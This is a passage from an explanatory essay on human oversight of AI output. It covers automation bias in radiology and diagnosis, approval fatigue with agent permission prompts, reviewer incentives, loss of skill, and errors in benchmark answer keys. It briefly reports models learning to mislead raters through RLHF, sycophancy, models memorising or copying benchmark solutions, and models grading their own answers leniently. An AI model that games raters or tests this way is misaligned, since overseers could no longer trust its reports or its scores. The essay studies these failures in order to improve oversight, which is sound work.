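The formula keeps her biases, so if she distrusts clumsy writing even when it has nothing to do with accuracy, the formula will penalise it in every summary. It also depends on somebody recording the features reliably, which may be the hardest part. Zhang and colleagues found that the weight researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable between rounds, as a formula would require, but their ratings of the qualities themselves did not. For clarity, the agreement between a person's two ratings was only 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With ratings this noisy, steady weights do little to make the formula's results reliable.

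### Legitimate disagreement

"Noise is the variability where you don't want it," Kahneman told The Conversation. Two underwriters at the same company are supposed to agree because they both speak for the company, whereas nobody wants film critics to agree about everything. Calling a disagreement noise assumes that the organisation wants one answer. A reasonable objection is that reviewers sometimes differ because they know different things, have different values, or are judging a case that really could go either way.

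Some disagreements come from the wording of a rule. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, participants had a rule against hashtags. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. Each could have applied their own reading consistently and still disagreed with the other on every tweet with such a hashtag, so training them to concentrate harder would not have helped.

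Clearer definitions may reduce this kind of disagreement. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three language models that read the same detailed definitions of harmful content labelled conversations unanimously more often than three people did. The researchers also examined 91 conversations in which most of the people judged the user's intent differently from most of the models, and found that the people made two recurring mistakes. Some of the human disagreement therefore came from error rather than different values. As with the developer's two agents, though, the models' agreement is only weak evidence that they were right.

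A retest can separate inconsistency from lasting differences between reviewers. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 outputs and disagree on 20. Some weeks later they judge the same outputs again, in a different order, and each changes 8 verdicts. Inconsistency alone would then account for about 8 of the 20 disagreements, since that is how often each reviewer disagrees with herself. The other 12 or so reflect lasting differences.

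The organisation could next give both reviewers the same background documents. If they then disagree on 15 outputs, different information probably accounted for about 5 of the earlier disagreements. If a written definition with examples reduces the number to 12, unclear wording probably accounted for another 3. The organisation should repeat the retest after each step, because better documents and definitions may also make each reviewer more consistent.

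That would leave about four lasting disagreements, which could still be errors. Ulery and colleagues found that some fingerprint examiners wrongly excluded matches much more often than others did, and a difference like that, if it lasts, is a difference in skill. To look for differences in values, the organisation can ask reviewers to record the facts separately from the verdict. If two reviewers agree that a summary leaves out a drug's side effect but only one thinks the omission matters, they disagree about values or about the likely harm. If they disagree about whether the side effect is missing, someone can check the summary.

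Ulery and colleagues think much of the examiners' inconsistency came from forcing borderline evidence into a few categories. An examiner who changes her mind about a borderline print may not have made a mistake either time, but what happens to the suspect still depends on who examined the print and when. Recording how close the decision was would at least let a court or manager know that another examiner might have decided differently.

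## How does seeing the machine's answer change a person's judgment?

The fingerprint examiners judged each pair of prints without knowing what anyone else had concluded. A person who checks a machine usually sees its answer, often before looking at the case herself. That answer may point her to something she would have missed or, if it is wrong, lead her into a mistake she would not have made alone.

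### Following a wrong answer and failing to look

Suppose a machine summarises an insurance claim and gives the payout as £4,000, but the figure in the file is £400. One reviewer has the summary and the file side by side on her screen and approves the summary anyway. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. A second reviewer never opens the file, because the last 200 summaries were right. Psychologists call this complacency. Putting the file on the same screen as the summary might help the second reviewer, but it would change nothing for the first, who already had it there.

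Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review that complacency and automation bias both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency appears mainly when people have other tasks to do. They pay less attention to the machine because it seldom needs any, and the longer nothing goes wrong, the safer this seems. Automation bias can start in the same way, when people accept the machine's answer instead of looking for more evidence. It can also happen when people look at contrary evidence without taking it in, like the radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla and missed it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are prone to both failures, and that simple practice or instructions do not prevent them.

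It is sensible to check a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one. The psychologist Neville Moray objected to calling people complacent unless they check less often than the machine's record and the consequences of an error would justify. Someone who rightly checks one output in ten will miss most of the errors without being careless.

### Experiments with mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

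| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every group of radiologists gave a different rating from the correct suggestion about a fifth of the time, so they were not simply copying the suggestions. But the inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and wrong about 80% of the time when it was wrong. If most of those wrong ratings matched the suggestion, these radiologists could hardly tell good suggestions from bad. The very experienced radiologists accepted just as many of the right suggestions but resisted many more of the wrong ones, so they seem to have had better judgment rather than a general distrust of machines.

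The fall of 60 percentage points overstates the harm, because it compares wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice. If an inexperienced radiologist would have been right half the time alone, correct suggestions raised her accuracy by 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by 30. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) also points out that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than this simulated one, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. Wrong advice can still make people less accurate than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals well below their baseline.

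*Automation bias in action*, a 2026 study by Taib and colleagues, tested ten mammogram readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme. They judged 60 cases without AI, then judged the same cases six weeks later with a commercial system that marks suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the system failed to mark. The median reader found 71% of these cancers without the system and 39% with it. Readers seem to have treated the absence of a mark as a sign that the image was normal, which is closer to complacency than to following bad advice.

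In 14 other cases, where the system had marked something harmless, readers were less likely to suspect cancer when they could see the marks. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the median reader correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the system and 21% without it. In one example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked a harmless area on their own, and only two did so with AI. Readers therefore reported less in both sets of cases, as they would if they had raised their criterion (c) for the second round. Every reader read the images first without the AI and then with it, so the study can't separate the AI's influence from the effect of rereading.

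An AI's marks can also direct attention to the right place. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a 2025 experiment, 12 radiologists read mammograms with and without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. With AI, they were more accurate overall and spent longer looking at the areas that contained lesions, according to RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*.

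### Advice that comes with reasons

A language model can explain its answer, and people may find the explanation persuasive even when the answer is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested this on 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

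Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points across all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores by about 28 points in each of those cases. The course did not fully protect doctors from the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without advice, so part of the difference may be the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

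People defer to human advisers too. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether they were told it came from an AI system or a human expert. Timing also matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both doctors and laypeople deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own opinion.

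The machine's answer can also change people's confidence even when it doesn't change their verdict. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists sometimes kept their rating but changed their confidence in it, usually because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. An organisation that asks reviewers for probabilities may therefore get estimates that reflect the machine's confidence rather than the reviewers' own.

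The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* reports that in February 2026 Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, two academics at the Wharton business school, introduced the term "cognitive surrender" to describe someone who "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own". Shaw and Nave gave people puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. People did better than they would have alone when the assistant was right, and worse when it was wrong.

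The term "surrender" goes further than "automation bias" because it implies that people never form a judgment of their own. But someone may copy an answer because the question matters little to her and she has good reason to think the assistant is usually right. She has surrendered only if she keeps copying when the stakes rise or the assistant's record gets worse.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a machine too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon a tool after seeing it make even a minor mistake, and to judge it more harshly than a human adviser who makes the same mistake. Losing some trust is reasonable, because an error is evidence about the machine, but it is wrong to abandon the machine for something less accurate.

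In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 Americans watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The rules made it best to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth. The average bid was 27 cents among people who had seen one error, 24 cents after three errors and 21 cents after five.

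Bids based only on the tool's record would have been 45, 35 and 25 cents. People therefore responded less to the errors than the record justified, and they undervalued the best tool most. This looks more like general caution than a harsh reaction to mistakes. That caution may have been reasonable, since ten attempts are a small sample and success also depended on the person's own instructions to the tool. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but found no significant difference.

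Ignoring a machine is sometimes the right response. Sánchez describes a system that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it independently, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

### When a pair does better than either alone

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They also did worse when the task was to make a decision than when it was to create something. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023,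 so most tested systems much weaker than current ones.

Simple arithmetic helps to explain why the better partner matters. Suppose a machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects 40% of them, or 20. If she also wrongly changes 3% of the 950 correct answers, she adds about 28 new errors, and the pair does worse than the machine would have done alone. With a machine that makes 300 errors, the same reviewer corrects 120 and adds 21. In general, if p is the machine's error rate, q the share of errors she corrects and s the share of correct answers she spoils, she improves the result only if

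p × q > (1 − p) × s

As the machine gets better, there are fewer errors for her to correct and more correct answers for her to spoil.

Later evidence is mixed. Sánchez reports a trial in which 50 doctors reasoned through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the doctors gained so little, but they may have asked poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial in which doctors using GPT-4 improved modestly on patient care tasks.

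In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Their reading workload was also 44% lower with AI. The trial did not test AI working alone, so it shows that radiologists did better with AI than without it, but not whether they did better than AI would have done by itself.

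Sánchez suggests that AI helps more when its output is easy to check. A radiologist can verify a mark by looking at that part of the image, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Neither trial tested this explanation.

### Why two layers of checking are not independent

Suppose a machine errs in 5% of cases and a reviewer misses 10% of those errors. Then 0.5% of all cases remain wrong. If seeing the machine's answer raises her misses to 60%, 3% remain wrong, which is six times as many. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, write the remaining error as

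p(1 − q)

where p is the machine's error rate and q is the chance that the reviewer catches an error. The formula is correct, but it's easy to put the wrong number into it. An organisation might measure the machine in one test and the reviewer in another, then multiply the results as if neither affected the other.

The reviewer's test results can understate how many of the machine's errors she will miss, even if she never sees its answer, because people and machines often find the same cases hard. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are hard. The machine gets 40 of these and 10 of the 900 easy ones wrong, so it errs in 5% of cases. The reviewer would miss an error in 55% of the hard cases and 5% of the easy ones, which gives her a miss rate of 10% in a test on a typical mix of cases. But most of the machine's errors are in hard cases. She misses 22 of those 40 errors and perhaps one of the 10 in easy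 cases, so about 2.3% of all cases remain wrong, instead of the 0.5% that a 10% miss rate would imply.

The miss rate also depends on how often the machine errs, because rare errors are easier to miss and reviewers become complacent when a machine is reliable. If an improved machine errs in 1% of cases instead of 5%, but the reviewer now misses half of its errors instead of a tenth, the share of cases that are still wrong after review stays at 0.5%. To measure the miss rate accurately, an organisation has to test its reviewers on real machine errors, with the machine's answers on the screen and errors about as frequent as in their normal work.

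### Repeated approval prompts

AI agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. A programmer may see dozens of these requests a day, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which is about its programming agent, describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests but rejected 39% of its proposed plans. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, because an attentive user would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were safe. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different one, not because they have found a danger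 in it.

Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is more informative. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

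Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start, so fatigue can't be the main problem, though it is consistent with the decline. Regular breaks might restore the early detection rate, which would still be poor. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic was also using the figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which gave it an interest in showing that people review badly.

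Many users had already set Claude Code to show them fewer approval requests. About half of command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. In those sessions, the person's only approval is a setting they may have chosen months ago.

### The cost of motivating careful review

A reviewer may stop checking because it isn't worth the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two Wharton professors, argue that the better a machine gets, the more an organisation has to pay for careful review. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

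Imagine a reviewer who earns a reward, R, for every document that turns out to be correct. A careful check costs her effort worth £1 and catches 90% of errors. If she approves without reading, the document is usually correct anyway. Checking raises her chance of the reward only when the machine has made an error and she catches it, so it pays her to check only if

R × p × 0.90 > £1

The reward must be about £22 when the machine errs in 5% of documents, £111 when it errs in 1%, and £1,111 when it errs in 0.1%. The organisation has to pay this on nearly every document, because nearly every document is correct.

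Yin and colleagues prove more generally that under any scheme that bases pay only on the accuracy of people's output, the payment needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the machine's errors become rarer. This includes schemes that use spot checks or bonuses for high overall accuracy. The payment may grow more slowly than in the example.

The proposed solution is to plant errors in a known share of documents and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If 5% of documents contain a planted error, a bonus of just over £22 is enough to make checking worthwhile for the reviewer. Because the organisation pays only for planted errors, the bonuses cost about £1 per document on average, however reliable the machine is. This works only if reviewers can't tell which documents contain planted errors without checking them.

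According to Knowledge at Wharton, Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational manager might delay adopting a better system, accept its occasional failures without review, or choose a less reliable system to keep people engaged. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes an earlier argument by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues that giving an AI system too much authority can lead people to put in less effort.

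These are mathematical models of people who respond to money and dislike effort. Many professionals also care about patients, clients or their own reputation, so a smaller reward might be enough for them. But these motives also give people less reason to check as the machine improves. For example, a nurse who checks a machine's doses to protect patients will protect fewer of them with each check.

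### Loss of skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. Pilots sometimes fly by hand partly to keep up their skills.

The most direct evidence from AI in medicine comes from colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, a system that highlights possible growths raised the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors who had used such a system performed without it.

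The researchers compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors they had recorded.

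The study is an early warning rather than proof. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and they had no comparison group of centres that went without it over the same six months, so a change in the season or the patients could have produced some of the drop. For instance, if doctors tended to use AI for patients more likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer to find. The study also can't show whether the doctors had become less able to see adenomas or were just looking less carefully without the highlights. Doctors would need practice to regain a lost ability, but they might start looking carefully again within days.

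If doctors use AI often enough, they could detect more overall even if they detect less when working without it. But a doctor who is supposed to catch what the system misses has to rely on her unaided skill, which appeared to decline.

### The case against relying on oversight

Mitchell and colleagues claim, in a position paper rather than an experiment, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who supervise AI agents over long periods lose the attention, critical judgment and knowledge of the work that supervision requires, and that developers make this worse by designing for speed and easy approval.

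They respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and asks the person to authorise them, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to learn their weaknesses. Their argument explains why adapting will be hard, but it isn't evidence that people will fail to adapt. Much of their evidence for lost skills also concerns people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who checked its work. Their claim that approval prompts dull attention has better support, including Anthropic's experiment.

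Mitchell and colleagues argue that clearer explanations and records would help but would not solve the problem, because people seldom read them closely and an explanation can itself be wrong. They also want employers to protect reviewers' attention and skills.

In 2022, Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He argues that these policies can do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and shifting the blame from the agency that chose it to the employee who approves its output. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that employee's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

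An imperfect reviewer is better than none if the agency would have used the machine anyway. Someone who misses 60% of a machine's errors still reduces the error rate from 5% to 3%, provided that she doesn't change too many correct answers to wrong ones. This defense of oversight fails if the agency would have rejected a machine with a 5% error rate and accepted it only because somebody would be checking.

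Another reply is that people affected by a decision should be able to appeal to a person. That is a good reason to offer appeals, but it doesn't show that an employee who approves hundreds of outputs a day will notice the wrong ones. Rules such as Article 14 partly address Green's criticism by requiring systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, but they don't require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

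Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit both to public review. For example, if an agency can tolerate errors in 1% of cases and its machine errs in 5%, it would have to show that its reviewers catch at least 80% of those errors before it used the machine.

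## What goes wrong when human judgments serve as the answer key?

To show that its reviewers catch 80% of a machine's errors, an agency has to know which outputs are wrong, and for most tasks it can find out only by asking more people. Developers also rely on human judgments to train and test their systems. For training, people label examples, such as emails that are junk, or compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these preferences to train a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like an answer, and then adjust the main model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. For testing, people write an answer key or grade the machine's answers against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain.

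### A key that is 90% correct

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the labeller who wrote the key got 900 of them right. Three machines take the test:

| Machine | Answers that are right | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 90% |
| Is as accurate as the labeller but makes independent errors | 90% | 82% |
| Copies the labeller, errors included | 90% | 100% |

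The perfect machine loses a mark on each of the 100 questions where the key is wrong. The second machine agrees with the key when both are right (0.9 × 0.9, or 81%) and when both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1, or 1%). In general, if a is the machine's accuracy, k is the key's accuracy and their errors are independent,

score = a × k + (1 − a) × (1 − k)

Another person as accurate as the labeller would also score 82%, so a developer might call that score "human-level". A machine with that score agrees with the labeller as often as a second person does, but is not necessarily right as often as a person. The developer would correctly rank the perfect machine above a human, but would rank the copying machine higher still, although it is no more accurate than the labeller.

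If the developer knows k, the formula can also give the machine's accuracy. A score of 86% implies an accuracy of 95%. A score of 95% implies an accuracy of 106%, which is impossible, so the errors can't be independent. The machine must have repeated at least 50 of the key's 100 mistakes.

A machine can reproduce the mistakes in an answer key without ever seeing the key. Random errors in its training labels tend to cancel out over thousands of examples, but if the labeller always applies a mistaken rule, the machine can learn that rule as easily as a correct one. If the same labeller also writes the answer key, the machine gets credit for repeating the mistake.

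### Cohen's kappa

Developers seldom know how accurate a key is, so they often report how well the labellers agree. Part of that agreement may be luck. Two people who each approve 90% of outputs at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

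Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge criticisms of research papers, some from human peer reviewers and some from AI models. Two scientists independently judged 908 of the criticisms. They agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, yet kappa was only 0.28. The table shows verdicts on 1,000 criticisms that would give these figures, assuming that both scientists accepted the same share:

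| | Second scientist: correct | Second scientist: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scientist: correct | 818 | 71 | 889 |
| First scientist: incorrect | 71 | 40 | 111 |
| Total | 889 | 111 | 1,000 |

The two scientists agree on 858 of the 1,000 criticisms. Each accepted 88.9% of them, so they would agree on about 80.3% by chance (0.889² + 0.111²), and kappa is (0.858 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803), or 0.28. Kappa is low because they agree mainly on criticisms they both accepted. The second scientist rejected only 40 of the 111 that the first called incorrect. If each had rejected half of all the criticisms, the same 85.8% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72.

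Kim and colleagues prefer another measure, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.82 for the same verdicts. By a common convention, 0.28 counts as "fair" agreement and 0.82 as "almost perfect". A table of the verdicts is more informative than either number because it shows how often a second expert confirms an error.

No measure of agreement can show that people's judgments are right. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. So if they agree on 85.8% of such questions, their average accuracy is at most about 93%, but it could be as low as 7% if shared misconceptions make them both wrong whenever they agree.

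Machines can agree closely with one another for the same reason. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), an astronomy project, human readers who labelled the outcomes of research questions agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.17. Two leading models from different companies reached 0.60, giving the same label in 67 of 90 cases, but neither agreed nearly as well with the human readers. The models may have understood the task better than the people did, or they may have misread it in the same way.

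### How often expert graders agree

Several recent evaluations measured agreement between experts, but on very different tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports the comparison of professional work discussed earlier. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) collected physicians' scores for clinicians' and AI models' answers to medical cases. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked answers from five AI models. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators scored AI answers to business cases.

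| Evaluation | Sample | Judgment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 220 tasks from 44 occupations | Which work product is better | 71% |
| Kim and colleagues | 743 criticisms of papers | How significant the criticism is (three levels) | 60% |
| Buckley and colleagues | Five sets of medical cases | Rubric score, within a tolerance | 67% to 95% |
| Philipp and colleagues | 3,800 exam-style questions, 200 of them marked by all ten physicians | Whether the answer is correct | κ = 0.61 |
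| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Ten assignments, three annotators each | Percentage score, within ten points | 47% |

These figures don't rank the professions by reliability. Buckley and colleagues counted two scores as agreeing if they were within one point on a scale from 0 to 5, or within 10% of the maximum on other scales. The physicians in the German study could see a reference answer while they marked. That probably helped them agree, but it could also have led all ten to accept a mistake in the reference. The business annotators wrote their own rubrics, and on one case their scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

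An automated grader can agree with human scores more often than people agree with each other, although developers often treat agreement between people as a ceiling. Buckley and colleagues call it an upper bound, but on one set of their cases Claude Opus 4.6 matched the physicians' scores 82% of the time, while physicians matched each other 77% of the time. The model's rate could be higher because they compared it with a reconciled or average score where one existed, which contains less noise than one physician's score.

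GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. But suppose each expert picks the better of two work products 82% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two experts would then agree about 71% of the time, while a grader that always picked the better product would agree with each expert 82% of the time. The automated grader's agreement with experts may therefore have had room to rise by 16 points, not just five.

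Graders can also agree on a rubric that rewards the wrong thing. Buckley and colleagues trained a model to imitate the physicians' scoring and used it to grade GPT-5 on 50 published cases, which typically run to about 1,080 words. When GPT-5 saw only about the first 40 words of each case and listed ten possible diagnoses, the list included the right one 42% of the time. Its first choice was right 12% of the time. A rubric that gives full credit when the right diagnosis appears anywhere in a list of ten may measure how well a model guesses from a patient's age and main symptom.

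### What raters reward

By 2023, developers commonly judged a language model by asking people for one overall score. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined what such scores measure. One group of crowdworkers rated outputs from 1 to 5, and another marked the errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because they take more effort to find.

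In a second experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to write assertively or cautiously. They also checked 300 outputs themselves for each type of error, to estimate which errors were really there. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive text. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, though this alone can't show that tone raised the scores, because better answers may also sound more assertive.

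Presentation affects experts' judgments too. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and stood out for formatting and layout, GPT-5 for accuracy. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to check its work for mistakes and its pages for layout problems, experts preferred its work about five percentage points more often. These experts weren't necessarily wrong, since a client may reasonably want a well-presented report. But a developer who uses their preferences to measure accuracy will overestimate a model that is good at layout.

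Raters may also prefer answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that supported a user's mistaken belief over a correct answer.

Replacing human raters with machines does not reliably remove such preferences. Philipp and colleagues found that four of five models marked their own answers more generously than unrelated models did, but Buckley and colleagues found no consistent favouritism of this kind in three larger models.

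### How approval can rise without accuracy

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly. Raters approve 90% of its correct answers, whatever their tone. They approve 40% of its wrong answers when the tone is cautious and 60% when it is assertive. The model's approval rate is then

cautious: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 75%

assertive: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 81%

The assertive version gains six points of approval without answering any more questions correctly. The cautious version would have to raise its accuracy from 70% to 82% to gain as much, which is probably much harder than changing its tone. The assertive version would still get about 80% approval if its accuracy fell to 68%. The same arithmetic applies to length, flattery or anything else that makes wrong answers more acceptable to raters.

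A reward model can turn a slight preference into a fixed habit. It commonly gives each answer a score, r, chosen so that

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If people choose the assertive version of an answer 60% of the time, its score will be about 0.4 higher than the other version's. A model trained only to maximise that score will write assertively every time, even though people chose the other version 40% of the time. Developers usually limit how far this training can change the model, which weakens the effect.

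Hosking and colleagues offered early evidence that this happens. Llama 2, trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. The models differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect more directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on human approval and gave people limited time to check the answers. The training made the models better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks.

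### Errors in expert-written tests

A test can be wrong even after experts have checked every question. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and a model solves one if its code passes a set of automatic tests. OpenAI chose the problems after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the 500, which one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). For example, one test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct program that used another name would fail.

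These 82 problems make up 16.4% of the test, and the review did not cover 362 others. A model that failed these 82 and solved every other problem would score 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on at least one of them its reasoning drew on knowledge of later versions of the software. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. Like the copying machine, a model can score higher on such a test by memorizing the answer key than by solving the problems well.

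OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the test's 731 public tasks, 286 of which an automated filter flagged for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, with five engineers assigned to each task, the engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but nobody examined the 445 unflagged tasks as closely.

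Some broken tasks reject correct programs, while others have tests too weak to catch incomplete ones, so the errors can raise or lower a score. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

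Experts make mistakes even in mathematics, where a proof can settle the answer. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked for Epoch AI, a research organisation. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12. In Tier 4, the hardest group, it corrected 12 of the original 50 and removed 7.

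As machines improve, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of the marks they lose. Suppose the key is wrong on 50 of a test's 1,000 questions, and a machine never gives the same wrong answer as the key. If the machine answers 70% of the other 950 questions correctly, it gets 285 of them wrong, so the faulty key accounts for 15% of its 335 lost marks. If it answers 98% correctly, it gets only 19 wrong, and the faulty key accounts for 72% of its 69 lost marks. An organisation can therefore find many of the errors with little work by rechecking the questions on which the best machines lose marks. It should also recheck some of the others, because a machine that shares the key's mistakes won't lose marks for them.

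### The Dawid-Skene model

When several people label the same items, an organisation can do better than take a majority vote. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates the right answers and each person's error rates together. For yes-or-no labels, each person has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, both unknown at first. A computer then:
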